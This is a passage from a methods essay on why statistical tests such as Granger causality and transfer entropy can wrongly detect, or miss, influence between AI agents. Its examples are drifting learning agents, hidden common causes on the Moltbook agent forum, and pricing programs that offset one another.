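| Whole trace, shuffling within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

With ordinary shuffling, the test flagged all but one of the 4,000 pairs.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes circular shifts as a restricted kind of permutation that preserves dependence over time. These shifts don't help with drift, because they move A's exploratory phase to a different part of B's run, so the original pair still looks more strongly linked than the shifted pairs.

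Papadopoulos and Psannis then checked that drift caused the false links. In the public goods game, the false-positive rate was 99.5% in the first 4,000 rounds and 3.05% in the last 4,000, so sample size was not the cause. Holding the exploration rate at 2% from the start reduced the false-positive rate over the full trace from 100% to 23.5%. The remaining false links presumably arose because agents also change their behaviour as they learn.

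Agents do not have to drift in the same way to produce false links. The false-link rate stayed at 100% when each agent started with a different level of exploration, and also when each agent's exploration declined at its own rate. Simulated coin tosses gave the same result without any agents. The test flagged every pair of series when the chance of heads fell over time in both, and also when it rose in one and fell in the other. It flagged only 5.8% of pairs when the coins had the same overall share of heads but no drift.

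Conditioning on a third agent, which can remove a false link when that agent drives the other two, made no difference here. When Papadopoulos and Psannis conditioned on one or two other drifting series, the test still flagged all 2,000 public goods pairs.

The false links were too large to ignore. In a sample of 400 null pairs from the public goods game, they had a median of 0.012 bits and a maximum of 0.018 bits. Of the links between agents that really were connected, 5% measured less than 0.0075 bits. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the connected pairs.

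Two series that drift are statistically dependent once an analyst pools them over time, so the test was arguably correct to detect dependence. Papadopoulos and Psannis accept this, but object that the investigator wanted to know whether one agent affected the other, which the test does not measure. They also found that ordinary shuffling gave positive results 100% of the time, whether or not they had added a real link, so a positive result was not informative about either dependence or influence.

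### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to discard the rounds in which the agents were still exploring. In the public goods game, this removed two thirds of the data and brought the rate of false links below 5%, to 3.05%. Agents rarely deviated from their usual action late in the run, and independent coin tosses with equally rare heads gave a similar rate of 2.65%, so the low figure isn't evidence that the method is especially cautious.

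In the congestion game, the rate after the same cut was 11.8%. Most of the difference came from the number of learners, not the game. Each public goods run had paired one learner with an opponent that never cooperated, while each congestion run had four learners. When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners into the public goods game, the rate after the cut rose from 3.05% to 8.20%. With one learner, 96% of the late series passed a standard test for stationarity, compared with only 44% with four. Agents that learn from one another may keep adapting after their exploration levels off, though the experiment did not establish this.

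Shuffling within blocks keeps all the data. Papadopoulos and Psannis divided the trace into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffled A's actions only inside each block. In the two-seller example, the analyst would shuffle A's actions separately in each half. A's cuts would stay common in the first half and rare in the second, so the shuffled copies would also have about 0.02 bits and the real pair would no longer stand out.

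Using 16 to 256 blocks gave false-positive rates near or below 5% in a smaller sample, but four blocks were too few and gave a rate of 78%.

The third remedy is to condition on time by adding the block number to what the analyst already knows about B. Combined with shuffling within blocks, this gave 5.05% in the public goods game and 8.55% in the congestion game.

A test that never fires has no false positives either, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also added links of known strength to the null pairs. With a set probability, B's action in a round became a copy of A's action in the round before. These are the detection rates in the public goods game:

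| Chance of copying | Shuffling within blocks | Conditioning on time | Discarding early rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.5% | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| 4% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 48.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 98.0% | 82.0% |

In the congestion game, at 4%, shuffling within blocks found 89.0% of the links and conditioning on time found 61.0%. None of the three methods found half of the weakest links in the table, even with a trace of 12,000 rounds. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that two agents are independent.

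None of the remedies got down to the 5% target in the public goods game with four learners. Discarding early rounds gave 8.20%, shuffling within blocks 9.80% and conditioning on time 20.25%. This game is probably the most relevant of the three settings for an investigator, since shared environments usually contain several agents that adapt to one another.

Block shuffling also fails when behaviour changes noticeably inside a block. Papadopoulos and Psannis replaced the slow decline in their coin tosses with faster, irregular swings, and the false-positive rate rose from 6.50% to 31.75%.

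Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, give a theoretical limit on this kind of error. The false-positive rate exceeds its target by at most

```
4 × sum over blocks of (block length − 1) × (change in A) × (change in B)
```

For agents that either cut or hold, "change" means the largest difference in the chance of a cut between any two moments in the block. The formula multiplies the two agents' changes, so the test stays accurate if either agent is steady. The proof assumes independent observations, so the limit applies to time series only by analogy. It is also very loose. In the slowly drifting coin tosses, the chance of heads changed by about 0.015 within a typical block, which gives a limit above 10 for a rate that cannot exceed 1. The measured rates are better evidence that the method works.

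The analyst has to assume something about how quickly the agents change, whichever test they use. Chen, Hore and Barber cite a proof by Shah and Peters that a test which controls false positives for every continuous distribution finds real links no better than chance.

### Links through a public signal

Papadopoulos and Psannis also tested agents that did play together. Each public goods run contained two learners, one agent that always cooperated, one that never did, and one that followed the majority of the previous round. Of the 20 ordered pairs, the six among the learners and the majority-follower were connected. With the early rounds discarded, the test found 593 of the 600 connected pairs across the 100 seeds.

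Papadopoulos and Psannis caution against reading this as strong evidence that the test detects influence. The agents saw only the number of cooperators, so one agent could affect another only by changing that number. But both agents in a pair received the same number each round, and two agents that react to the same number will act alike even if neither affects the other. Either could explain the test's positive result. A public price list creates the same ambiguity because it can be both a mediator and a common cause.

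Another of their experiments avoids the problem. Two learners played a game with three agents that ignored everything they saw and cooperated at random, less and less often over time. A learner could not influence these random agents, but they could influence a learner through the count of cooperators. On the full trace, ordinary shuffling flagged 93.83% of the impossible links from learner to random agent. With early rounds discarded, it flagged 5.67% of those links and 57.50% of the possible links from random agent to learner. Shared input can't explain that difference, because the random agents used no input.

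Shuffling within blocks gave 5.50% and 43.17%, so here it missed more real links than discarding data did. The random agents' behaviour changed slowly, and block shuffling preserves slow changes in the surrogates, so any influence that acts through those changes looks like ordinary drift. If one seller's gradual price rise over several months led another seller to raise prices, this method would probably miss the influence.

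### Spurious regression

Economists have long known a version of this problem. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. With 50 observations per series, about three quarters of the pairs showed a significant relationship on the standard test. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the test gave a false positive 96% of the time.

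They recommended analysing the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. This reduced the error rate to 8% for single pairs of random walks, but they warned that it would not always work. For a slightly different kind of series, the test on changes still gave false positives about twice as often as it should.

A learning agent's chance of cutting its price stays between 0 and 1 and may follow a fixed schedule, so it is not a random walk. *Spurious Regression and Trending Variables* (Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària, 2007) analyses series that behave more like this. It shows that fixed trends and sudden jumps in level also produce spurious regressions between independent series, and that a false finding becomes more likely as the sample grows. The problem disappears if only one of the two series is non-stationary, which agrees with the multiplication in Chen, Hore and Barber's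 formula.

Using changes in actions also worked for the simulated agents, with 5.0% false positives in a sample of 200 pairs. But this method tests whether a change in A's action predicts a change in B's, so it might miss a seller that reacts to the level of a rival's price, for example by cutting its own price whenever the rival is cheaper.

### Agents that change after deployment

Deployed agents can drift even without an exploration schedule. An operator may rewrite the instructions, switch to a newer model or keep training the agent while customers use it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it trains its Composer agent on interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours.

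An update can suddenly change a pricing agent's behaviour, and updates to two agents can create an apparent link between them even when they happen at different times. Suppose A and B ignore each other for 400 days. A's operator installs an update after day 100 and B's operator after day 200, and each update reduces the chance of a price cut from 50% to 10%. Over the whole trace, B cuts on 40% of the days after A cuts and on 28% of the days after A holds. Controlling for B's own last move narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it. If both operators had switched to the same new model on the same day, its release would also have been a common cause of the two changes.

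An investigator who knows the update dates can split the trace at each one and shuffle only within the pieces. Someone outside both companies will often not know the dates. Checking each agent separately for drift is then worthwhile, because the risk of a false link largely disappears if one of them is steady. The investigator can also choose the blocks by halving the trace until every piece passes a test for stationarity. When Papadopoulos and Psannis did this while conditioning on time, the false-positive rate was 5.45%, but they found only 14.0% of the links with a 2% chance of copying, compared with 21.0% when they used 32 equal blocks.

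Real traces may be too short for any of this. The Bundeskartellamt reported that German petrol stations changed prices 18 times a day in early 2024. At that rate, a station would need about 22 months to produce 12,000 price changes, and a pricing agent with a new version every five hours would make about four changes per version. If successive versions behave almost identically, a block could safely span many of them, but the investigator would have to know or assume this.

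Neuroscientists face similar difficulties with brain recordings. Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, explain that the usual estimators assume stationarity so that they can pool observations over time. The alternative is to repeat an experiment many times and pool observations from the same moment in each repetition. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried this with 30 to 50 runs of their games, and it flagged 3 of 60 null pairs. Operators could do the same by rerunning their agents in a copy of the environment. A market has only one history, however, and Papadopoulos and Psannis found no remedy for a single trace when the source and speed of the drift are unknown.

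## Hidden common causes and sorting in content streams

Drift produces false links between agents whose behaviour changes, but a hidden common cause can produce them even between agents that behave consistently for the whole trace. In that case, neither testing for stationarity nor collecting a longer trace will help.

### Two markets with identical prices

In the earlier two-seller example, B reacted to A's last price by 80 cents per euro. Now imagine a second market in which neither seller looks at the other. Both follow a demand signal, D, such as the number of people searching for the product, which the analyst cannot see. D has variance 1 and is independent from hour to hour. It reaches A after one hour and B after two:

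```
A(t) = D(t−1) + noise,    noise variance 0.25
B(t) = D(t−2) + noise,    noise variance 0.25
```

The two markets compare as follows:

| | B follows A | Both follow D |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1.25 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Variance of B | 0.8² × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Covariance of B(t) with A(t−1) | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 | variance of D = 1 |
| All other covariances | 0 | 0 |
| Change in B if someone raises A by €1 | €0.80 | 0 |

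In the second market, A's price predicts B's because it is an early, noisy measure of the demand, D, that reaches B an hour later. D accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in A's price, so the best estimate of D is 0.8 times A's price, and the regression coefficient is also 0.8, as in the first market. The Granger statistic is 1.02 in both markets, and with Gaussian noise the transfer entropy is 0.51 nats in both.

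If D and the noise are Gaussian, the variances and covariances determine the joint distribution of the two price series. Each possible trace therefore has the same probability in both markets, and no test on the prices can tell the markets apart. With other distributions, the 80-cent rule would no longer fit the second market exactly, but some other rule would. The analyst could always suppose that B looks at A's last price and then draws its own at random from the distribution of B's prices observed after that price. To rule this out, the analyst needs outside knowledge of what kinds of rule B might use.

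If demand persisted from one hour to the next, B's past prices would be a second noisy measure of demand and help predict A's prices. The test would then indicate feedback between two sellers who ignore each other.

Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, found the same problem in physics. They simulated two systems, each with three variables, X, Y and Z, and analysed only X and Y. Transfer entropy gave similar evidence of influence from X to Y in both systems. But when they reset X from outside, Y's response lasted in one system and was only brief in the other, where Z drove both X and Y over longer periods.

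An analyst who records D can solve the problem, because A's price adds nothing to the prediction of B once D is known. An approximate record helps less. If the analyst has a search index that equals D plus noise of variance 0.25, including it lowers F from 1.02 to 0.22. That value would still be highly significant with 100 hours of data, and the estimated effect would be a 44-cent change in B's price for each euro change in A's. If D stays hidden, an analyst with a record of what B read can sometimes correct the estimate by front-door adjustment.

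### Common causes among AI agents

AI agents have several common causes that human traders and writers lack, or have to a lesser degree. An outside investigator can usually record only part of each:

| Common cause | What an outsider may be able to record | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same underlying model | The model's name, if the operator publishes it | The exact version and settings |
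| Similar prompts | Public self-descriptions | The instructions themselves |
| Same news or data feed | Public feeds, with times | Private feeds, and who reads which feed |
| Same human operator | Linked accounts, matching posting times | What the operator told the agent |
| Simultaneous updates | Release dates of models and agent software | Changes that an operator makes privately |

A fixed model or prompt shared by two agents can't by itself make their price series move together. It makes both agents respond the same way to the same input, so it strengthens the effect of a shared feed. In studies that compare many agents at once, however, a shared fixed trait is enough to make some pairs more alike than others.

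Comparing only agents that run on the same model removes the differences between models. Running on different models does not make agents independent, however. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' outputs resemble each other far more than different people's do, and Jiang and colleagues, who found this pattern across more than 70 models and attributed it to training on human feedback.

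Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, has had all of these problems. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of about 148,000 agents during the forum's first month. Commands in a fixed format for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 made up 356,389 posts on February 9, or 96% of that day's total. An agent may have joined in because it saw others doing so or because its owner told it to, and the command looks the same in both cases.

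Human operators are probably the hardest of these causes to deal with. As Feng and colleagues report, Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of activity to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones and found that people had started many of the forum's viral phenomena.

Owners also keep intervening after they set up an agent. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents kept producing varied posts tended to supply broad source material and to change it when the output became repetitive. So two agents may change their subject in the same week because their owners read the same article. Only 35% of the agents in Feng and colleagues' data have a linked owner account on X, and the link doesn't reveal what the owner wrote.

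### Why similarity looks like contagion

Sociologists have long asked whether friends behave alike because they influence each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) describes two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be falling down. Stopping Joey would tend to stop Ian only if Joey's example influenced him.

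Influence that passes along the links of a network goes by the name of *contagion*. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar individuals to form links in the first place. Shalizi and Thomas show that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom individuals link to and how they behave, observational data can't separate contagion from homophily without further assumptions. For two agents on a forum, the diagram without any influence is:

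```
A's earlier post <-- A's trait --> link <-- B's trait --> B's later post
```

The link could be a reply or a shared forum. It is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Although A's trait carries no information about B's across all pairs of agents, it does among linked pairs, because matching traits helped to create the link. A's post is then a clue to A's trait, which is a clue to B's trait and so to B's later post.

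Suppose half of all agents have a prompt about cryptocurrency and half have one about philosophy. Each writes about its own subject 90% of the time and about the other subject 10% of the time. In 80% of linked pairs, the two prompts match. No agent influences any other, but the chance that B's next post is about cryptocurrency still depends on A:

| Pairs compared | After A wrote about cryptocurrency | After A wrote about philosophy |
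|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50% | 50% |
| Linked pairs | 69% | 31% |
| Linked pairs where B's previous post was about cryptocurrency | 87% | 71% |

The last row controls for B's own past, as Granger's test does. This reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because one post only partly reveals a prompt. A long history of B's posts would reveal a fixed prompt almost completely, but the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote only seven posts. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) adds that a trait can affect how individuals change as well as where they start, so two agents with the same record today may still develop differently. Shalizi and Thomas found that neither adding a third individual nor assuming that all relationships are linear with independent noise removes the problem.

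### The argument from asymmetry

In a 2007 study of the spread of obesity among friends, Christakis and Fowler proposed a way to distinguish influence from homophily. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. Similarity is mutual, so if homophily were the whole explanation, Joey's past should predict Ian's present about as well as Ian's past predicts Joey's present. A larger regression coefficient for Joey's past would suggest that Joey influences Ian.

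Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on a simulated network in which no one influenced anyone else. Each of 400 individuals had a hidden trait between 0 and 1. People with similar traits were more likely to know each other, and each named one acquaintance as a friend, favouring those with traits near the middle of the range. Everyone's behaviour depended only on their own trait, through a curved relationship, and changed faster for those with a high trait. In 5,000 runs, the difference between the two coefficients was positive about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

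The argument failed because the people who were named differed systematically from the people who named them, and because the relationship between trait and behaviour was nonlinear. Two people also needn't be each other's closest match. In Ogburn's example, Pat, an injured runner, names Lee, the acquaintance most similar to Pat, but Lee names Lou, a member of Lee's support group who is a closer match to Lee than Pat is.

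The asymmetry argument probably fails on Moltbook, even though almost every link there goes one way. Feng and colleagues found that only 2.9% of commenting relationships were mutual, and *Agents in the Wild*, a study of nine days of activity, put the figure at 4.1%. Agents that attract many comments probably differ from those that write them, which is one of the two conditions under which the argument fails.

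Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, individuals started with a random choice between two options and then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. Their traits had no effect on the choice, but individuals with similar traits tended to be neighbours. Eventually each trait group largely settled on one option, and the association between trait and option could reverse within a single run. An investigator who found that agents on one model preferred a certain topic might therefore attribute the preference to the model when the agents had copied each other.

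### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The direct solution is to record the trait. Recording either the part that affects behaviour or the part that affects linking is enough, since each closes the path between the two posts. For AI agents, this would mean obtaining the prompts, the models and the operators' later instructions. These are easier to obtain than a measure of human personality, but only the operators can supply them.

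Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a method that ignores the links. The analyst divides the agents at random into two halves, predicts one half's behaviour from the other half's previous behaviour while controlling for the first half's own past, and averages the results over many random divisions. Because the analyst never selects pairs by their links, homophily doesn't create a false association. The test has little statistical power, and they say it fails if one individual's trait affects another's behaviour directly. It would also fail in the market where both sellers follow D, because demand reaches some agents before others whether or not they are linked.

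An easier approach is to find clusters in the network and control for cluster membership, assuming that members of a cluster have similar traits. On Moltbook, the forums are ready-made clusters. Shalizi and Thomas expect this approach to reduce the confounding but generally not to eliminate it.

If the effect can't be estimated, it may still be possible to put limits on it. Shalizi and Thomas left this for future research, and Ogburn reports that Ver Steeg and Galstyan later derived limits on the association that fixed traits can produce. The two-seller example shows how such limits work. Suppose D accounts for a share s of the variance in A's price, and B may respond to A, to D or to both. In a linear model, the two price series then fit any effect of A on B in the range

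```
0.8 ± 0.6 × √( s / (1 − s) )    euros per euro
```

With s = 0.8, as in the second market, the range runs from −0.40 to 2.00, so the analyst can't tell whether B follows A's price up or undercuts it. With s = 0.2, it runs from 0.50 to 1.10. Zero lies outside the range whenever s is below 0.64, so an analyst who can show that hidden demand explains less than 64% of A's price movements can conclude that A influences B. The evidence for s has to come from outside the price series.

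The last suggestion is to build a *neutral model*, which contains every relevant process except the one being tested. For a forum, this would be a simulation in which agents join, post and leave as real ones do but never react to each other. Influence is a plausible explanation only for patterns the simulation can't reproduce.

Ogburn separates homophily from *shared environment*, where linked individuals are exposed to the same outside events. Data from several separate networks can help account for shared environment if each event affects only one network. News and model updates would reach several agent forums at once, so this approach would work better for events inside a single forum, such as a change to its rules.

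### Convergence within Moltbook forums

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (June 2026), Li, Han and colleagues tried to separate sorting from influence on Moltbook. They drew on 3.1 million posts from Moltbook's first 100 days and selected 42 topical forums, with 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. They converted each post in these forums into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the posts in each forum were week by week.

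Similarity rose in 23 of the 42 forums, and the rise was significant in 12 after correction for multiple tests. It fell significantly in eight. The average forum became slightly more uniform while a random sample from all 42 became more varied, so the forums grew less alike.

On its own, this pattern would fit contagion. Li, Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents gradually adopted their forum's style, these agents should have converged most. But they showed no significant convergence in any of the forums that had converged overall.

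A forum can become more uniform without any agent changing. Suppose two posts by "typical" members have a similarity of 0.6, and any other pair of posts has a similarity of 0.2. If typical members write half the posts, the average similarity between posts is 0.30. If other members leave and typical members then write 80% of the posts, the average rises to 0.46.

Li, Han and colleagues found two signs of this kind of sorting. The first posts of 21,849 newcomers had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to another forum chosen at random. Agents whose posts were more typical of their forum also stayed a little longer, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40, and posted more often.

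The newcomer result is statistically solid. Its t statistic of 86.6 assumes that the newcomers are independent, but Ogburn warns that network data contain less information than their size suggests. By her formula, a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of newcomers would reduce the effective sample size from 21,849 to about 100. The t statistic would then be about 6, which is still large.

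The study provides good evidence against slow adaptation but much weaker evidence against influence in general, because a language model can adapt to a text as soon as it reads it. If a newcomer read the forum before writing its first post, that post may already reflect the forum's influence, and the agent would then have no further adapting to do. Immediate adaptation would produce both the similar first posts and the lack of convergence among long-staying agents. Comparing the same agent's posts in different forums would help, although Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents took part in only one.

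Li, Han and colleagues checked for some common causes. They subtracted each week's platform-wide average to remove drift that affected all forums, such as the effect of a model update. With that average removed, similarity rose in 32 of the 42 forums, significantly in 21. They also tested whether agents' public descriptions explained the newcomers' choices, but these accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in how similar first posts were to their forum. The data didn't include the agents' prompts, which may contain much more than the public descriptions, and they leave open how far prompts drive the sorting.

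A later study by Lai and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding. They followed 30,076 regularly active agents in a collection of 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June, and found that each agent's output became less varied and that agents became slightly more similar to one another. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured similarity. Lai and colleagues compared each text with the five most similar texts by other agents, while Li, Han and colleagues averaged over all pairs. If agents form tight groups that move apart, the nearest texts become more similar while the average pair becomes less so. Influence between agents could explain Lai and colleagues' finding, but so could a shared model that falls into repetition or owners who stop supplying new material.

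They also found that in communities with more novel agents, the other agents' output was more varied. Novel agents may inspire the others, or agents with inventive owners may choose the same forums. The second explanation is the confounding that Shalizi and Thomas described.

### Tests of socialization

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence on individual agents. Their February study defines socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents. Its most useful test works like this:

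1. Take an agent that commented on a post.
2. Measure how similar the agent's own posts were to that post before the comment, for example over its previous 20 posts.
3. Measure the same thing for the next 20 posts, and take the difference.
4. Repeat the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent didn't comment on.

Comparing an agent with itself removes the effect of fixed traits, such as a prompt that never changes. The random post removes the effect of general trends in topics on Moltbook. The average change was about zero, and the results for real and random posts largely overlapped.

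This design deals with hidden common causes better than the others here, but it could miss influence that is brief or limited to one topic. If one of the next 20 posts echoed the original with a similarity of 0.6 and the rest stayed at 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.02. Agents also choose what to comment on. If they tend to comment on subjects they are already writing about, the similarity of their own posts to the original would normally fall afterwards, which could hide a real effect. The test also can't detect the influence of posts that agents read without commenting.

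Li, Li and Zhou also asked whether agents move towards the kind of post that earned them upvotes. They compared each agent's most and least popular posts with what it wrote next, then shuffled the scores and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled scores gave nearly the same results.

Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about upvotes. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity between an agent's posts and its self-description fell from 0.345 before its most popular post to 0.256 afterwards. They attributed the drop to the reward, but they also found that agents' posts and comments drift away from their descriptions during the first week anyway, so splitting an agent's history at almost any point might show a decline. They did not report the same calculation for a randomly chosen post. Li, Li and Zhou's test includes a comparison of that kind, using shuffled scores, which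 makes their negative result more convincing.

They conclude that an agent's development seems to come from its underlying model or initial prompt. This goes beyond their evidence, because they had no data on prompts or models. Owners steering their agents from outside would explain the lack of a detectable response to other agents equally well.

### Emotional contagion in threads

Evidence of influence is stronger within single threads. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label hostile posts and comments. They found that 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise, a pattern they call contagion.

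*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) studied negative sentiment in 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Replies to negative posts or comments were neutral 53.4% of the time and negative 29.7% of the time, so the authors describe the main pattern as neutralisation.

The two studies disagree less than their descriptions suggest. A negative post can make a negative reply more likely even if most replies are not negative. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that about 30% of replies to negative parents were negative, compared with about 20% when they matched replies with parents at random. This association is in the same direction as the one Feng and colleagues found.

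Randomly matching replies to posts removes any influence of the parent post on the reply, but it also removes the topic, forum and date they share. Suppose a platform has two equally busy forums whose agents ignore the tone of the posts they answer. In one forum, 10% of posts and replies are negative, and in the other 40% are. Across the platform, 34% of replies to negative posts would be negative, compared with 25% after random matching. The forums' different subjects alone would produce this nine-point gap, which is nearly as large as the one on Moltbook.

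Hasan and Shahid (2026), in *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, also found that agents have distinct emotional signatures, whose stability depends on context. If irritable agents prefer hostile threads, they will reply with hostility there even if they would be just as hostile elsewhere. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative parents dropped from 29.7% to 23.5%. A few prolific agents may therefore account for much of the pattern, although the overall share of negative replies may also have fallen.

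Ben chaabane and colleagues also looked for influence from one day to the next. The average mood of posts correlated at 0.55 with the mood of comments on the same day and at 0.54 with the mood of comments on the next day. They see little evidence of delayed spread in this result. One would also expect two nearly equal correlations if posts and comments both followed news that changes over several days.

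The designs differ in which alternatives to influence they remove:

| Comparison | Fixed traits of agents | News of the day | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agents over many weeks (Li, Han and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No |
| Before and after a comment, against a random post (Li, Li and Zhou) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Before and after an agent's most popular post (Feng and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
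| Threads with and without early hostility (Feng and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Real against randomly matched replies (Ben chaabane and colleagues) | No | No | No |

The existing data allow a stricter test of contagion in threads. An analyst could shuffle replies only between threads in the same forum on the same day, rather than across the whole platform, much as block shuffling exchanges actions only within a short period. Shuffling only replies by the same agent would also remove differences in temperament. Any remaining excess of hostile replies to hostile posts could still come from the thread's subject, since an inflammatory subject can provoke both. Separating the effect of a post's tone from that of its subject would require showing agents randomly chosen versions of the same post that differ in tone.

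## Feedback, timing and what price records can show

Drift and hidden common causes mainly make agents appear linked when they do not affect each other. Feedback can instead hide real influence in the trace, when agent B reacts to agent A and the reaction changes what both of them see.

### Influence that cancels out

Suppose A and B trade in the same market, and the price's distance from €100 is the sum of their two pushes:

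```
P(t) = A(t) + B(t)
```

A trades for its own reasons. B's job is to hold the price at €100, and it offsets each of A's trades within the same recorded step, so B(t) = −A(t) and P(t) = 0. The price record is therefore flat, with no variation to analyze using Granger causality or transfer entropy, even though A's trades determine all of B's.

A partial offset can also hide A's influence. Suppose A's pushes have variance 1 and other traders add noise with variance 0.25. Without B, A accounts for 80% of the variance in the price. If B offsets 90% of each push, the remaining tenth has variance 0.01, so A accounts for 0.01/0.26, or about 4%. The evidence that A affects the price therefore gets weaker as B offsets more of each push.

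A log of each agent's trades would show that the agents are linked, because the two columns have a correlation of −1, but not which agent influences the other. B's past trades are A's with the sign reversed, so a Granger test on the two columns detects no influence, and the numbers would be the same if A were offsetting B instead. To find the direction, the analyst would need time stamps fine enough to show whose trade came first.

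State histories have the same problem. If A changes a stock level from 40 to 55 and B restores it to 40 a minute later, hourly snapshots show 40 throughout. A temporal table, which keeps every version of a row, would contain both edits.

Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that effects do not cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness. This is reasonable when effects could cancel only by coincidence, but it is a poor assumption when an agent is designed to cancel them, for example to keep a price, a stock level or a queue steady.

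Whether A influences the price here depends on what B does. Forcing A to buy more would leave the price at €100 as long as B kept offsetting A's trades. If B went offline, A's trades would move the price immediately.

### Reactions between snapshots

Influence can also disappear because the record is too coarse. Let each agent respond to the other's last price, with independent noise of variance 1:

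```
A(t+1) = 0.8 B(t) + noise
B(t+1) = 0.8 A(t) + noise
```

Substituting one equation into the other gives the relationship over two steps:

```
A(t+2) = 0.64 A(t) + noise
B(t+2) = 0.64 B(t) + noise
```

An analyst with snapshots of every second step sees two unrelated series, each of which depends only on its own past. A's price at an even step depends on B's at the odd step before, which depends on A's at the even step before that. B's even-step prices never enter this chain. The result therefore changes with the way the environment records prices:

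| Record | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Every step | F = 0.49 in each direction |
| Every second step | F = 0 in each direction, and no correlation |
| Every third step | F = 0.23 in each direction |
| Averages over two steps | A correlation of 0.8 within the same period |

Comparing several snapshot intervals would help, but only if a finer record exists. Taking more snapshots at the same interval would not help. Real agents' reaction times vary, so a link will rarely vanish completely, though it may become too weak to detect.

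Averaging preserves the link but loses its direction, as does any record in which both agents react within a single step. Suppose each price has a variance of 1.25, the covariance within the same hour is 1, and nothing carries over from one hour to the next. At least three markets fit:

| Rule within the hour | Noise variance | Change in B if someone raises A by €1 |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.8 A + noise | 0.45 | €0.80 |
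| A = 0.8 B + noise | 0.45 | 0 |
| A = 0.5 B + noise, B = 0.5 A + noise | 0.5625 for each | €0.50 |

If the noise is Gaussian, any given trace is equally likely under each of these markets. The data give three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but a model of mutual reaction has four unknowns (two reactions and two noise variances).

Exact time stamps can mislead too when agents act on forecasts. Suppose A cuts its price the day after its warehouse fills up, and its page shows the stock level. B has learned this, so it cuts its own price as soon as the page shows a full warehouse, a day before A does. B's cuts come first in the price record, so a Granger test would indicate influence from B to A. But forcing B to cut would not affect A, whereas changing A's habit would eventually change what B does, so the influence runs from A to B.

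### Convergent cross mapping

In a tightly coupled system, Granger's test can miss real influence because B's own past already contains A's effects. Convergent cross mapping, which George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, makes use of this. If A influences B, then B's history should carry enough information to reconstruct A:

1. Describe B's state at each moment by its last few prices, for example the last three.
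2. For a given moment, find the other moments at which B's last three prices were most similar.
3. Average A's prices at those moments, giving more weight to the closest matches, to estimate A's price now.
4. Compare the estimates with A's real prices, and repeat with longer stretches of the trace.

If the estimates improve with more data and then level off, that is evidence that A influences B. The direction can be confusing, because the estimates of A come from B's history.

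The method suits systems that follow fairly exact rules and keep returning to similar states. It would not work on the raw prices of Eisen's two booksellers, which never returned to an earlier level until the crash. Heavy randomness in either agent's choices makes the reconstruction less accurate. If A controls B so tightly that B's price is a function of A's, each price can be recovered from the other's history, and the method wrongly indicates influence in both directions. A strong hidden common cause can produce the same false result for two agents that ignore each other.

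### Four explanations for similar prices

Pricing programs combine these difficulties, since they can react to each other within minutes and often read the same prices that they change. If two sellers' prices move together at a high level, at least four mechanisms could explain it. They differ in what would follow a single forced price cut:

| Mechanism | After a forced cut by A | After a forced cut by B |
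|---|---|---|
| Shared costs | B does not react | A does not react |
| B follows A | B cuts, then rises again with A | A does not react |
| Mutual reaction | B cuts, and A responds to B's cut | A cuts, and B responds to A's cut |
| Reward and punishment | B cuts until A has lost what it gained, then both return to the high price | The same, with the roles reversed |

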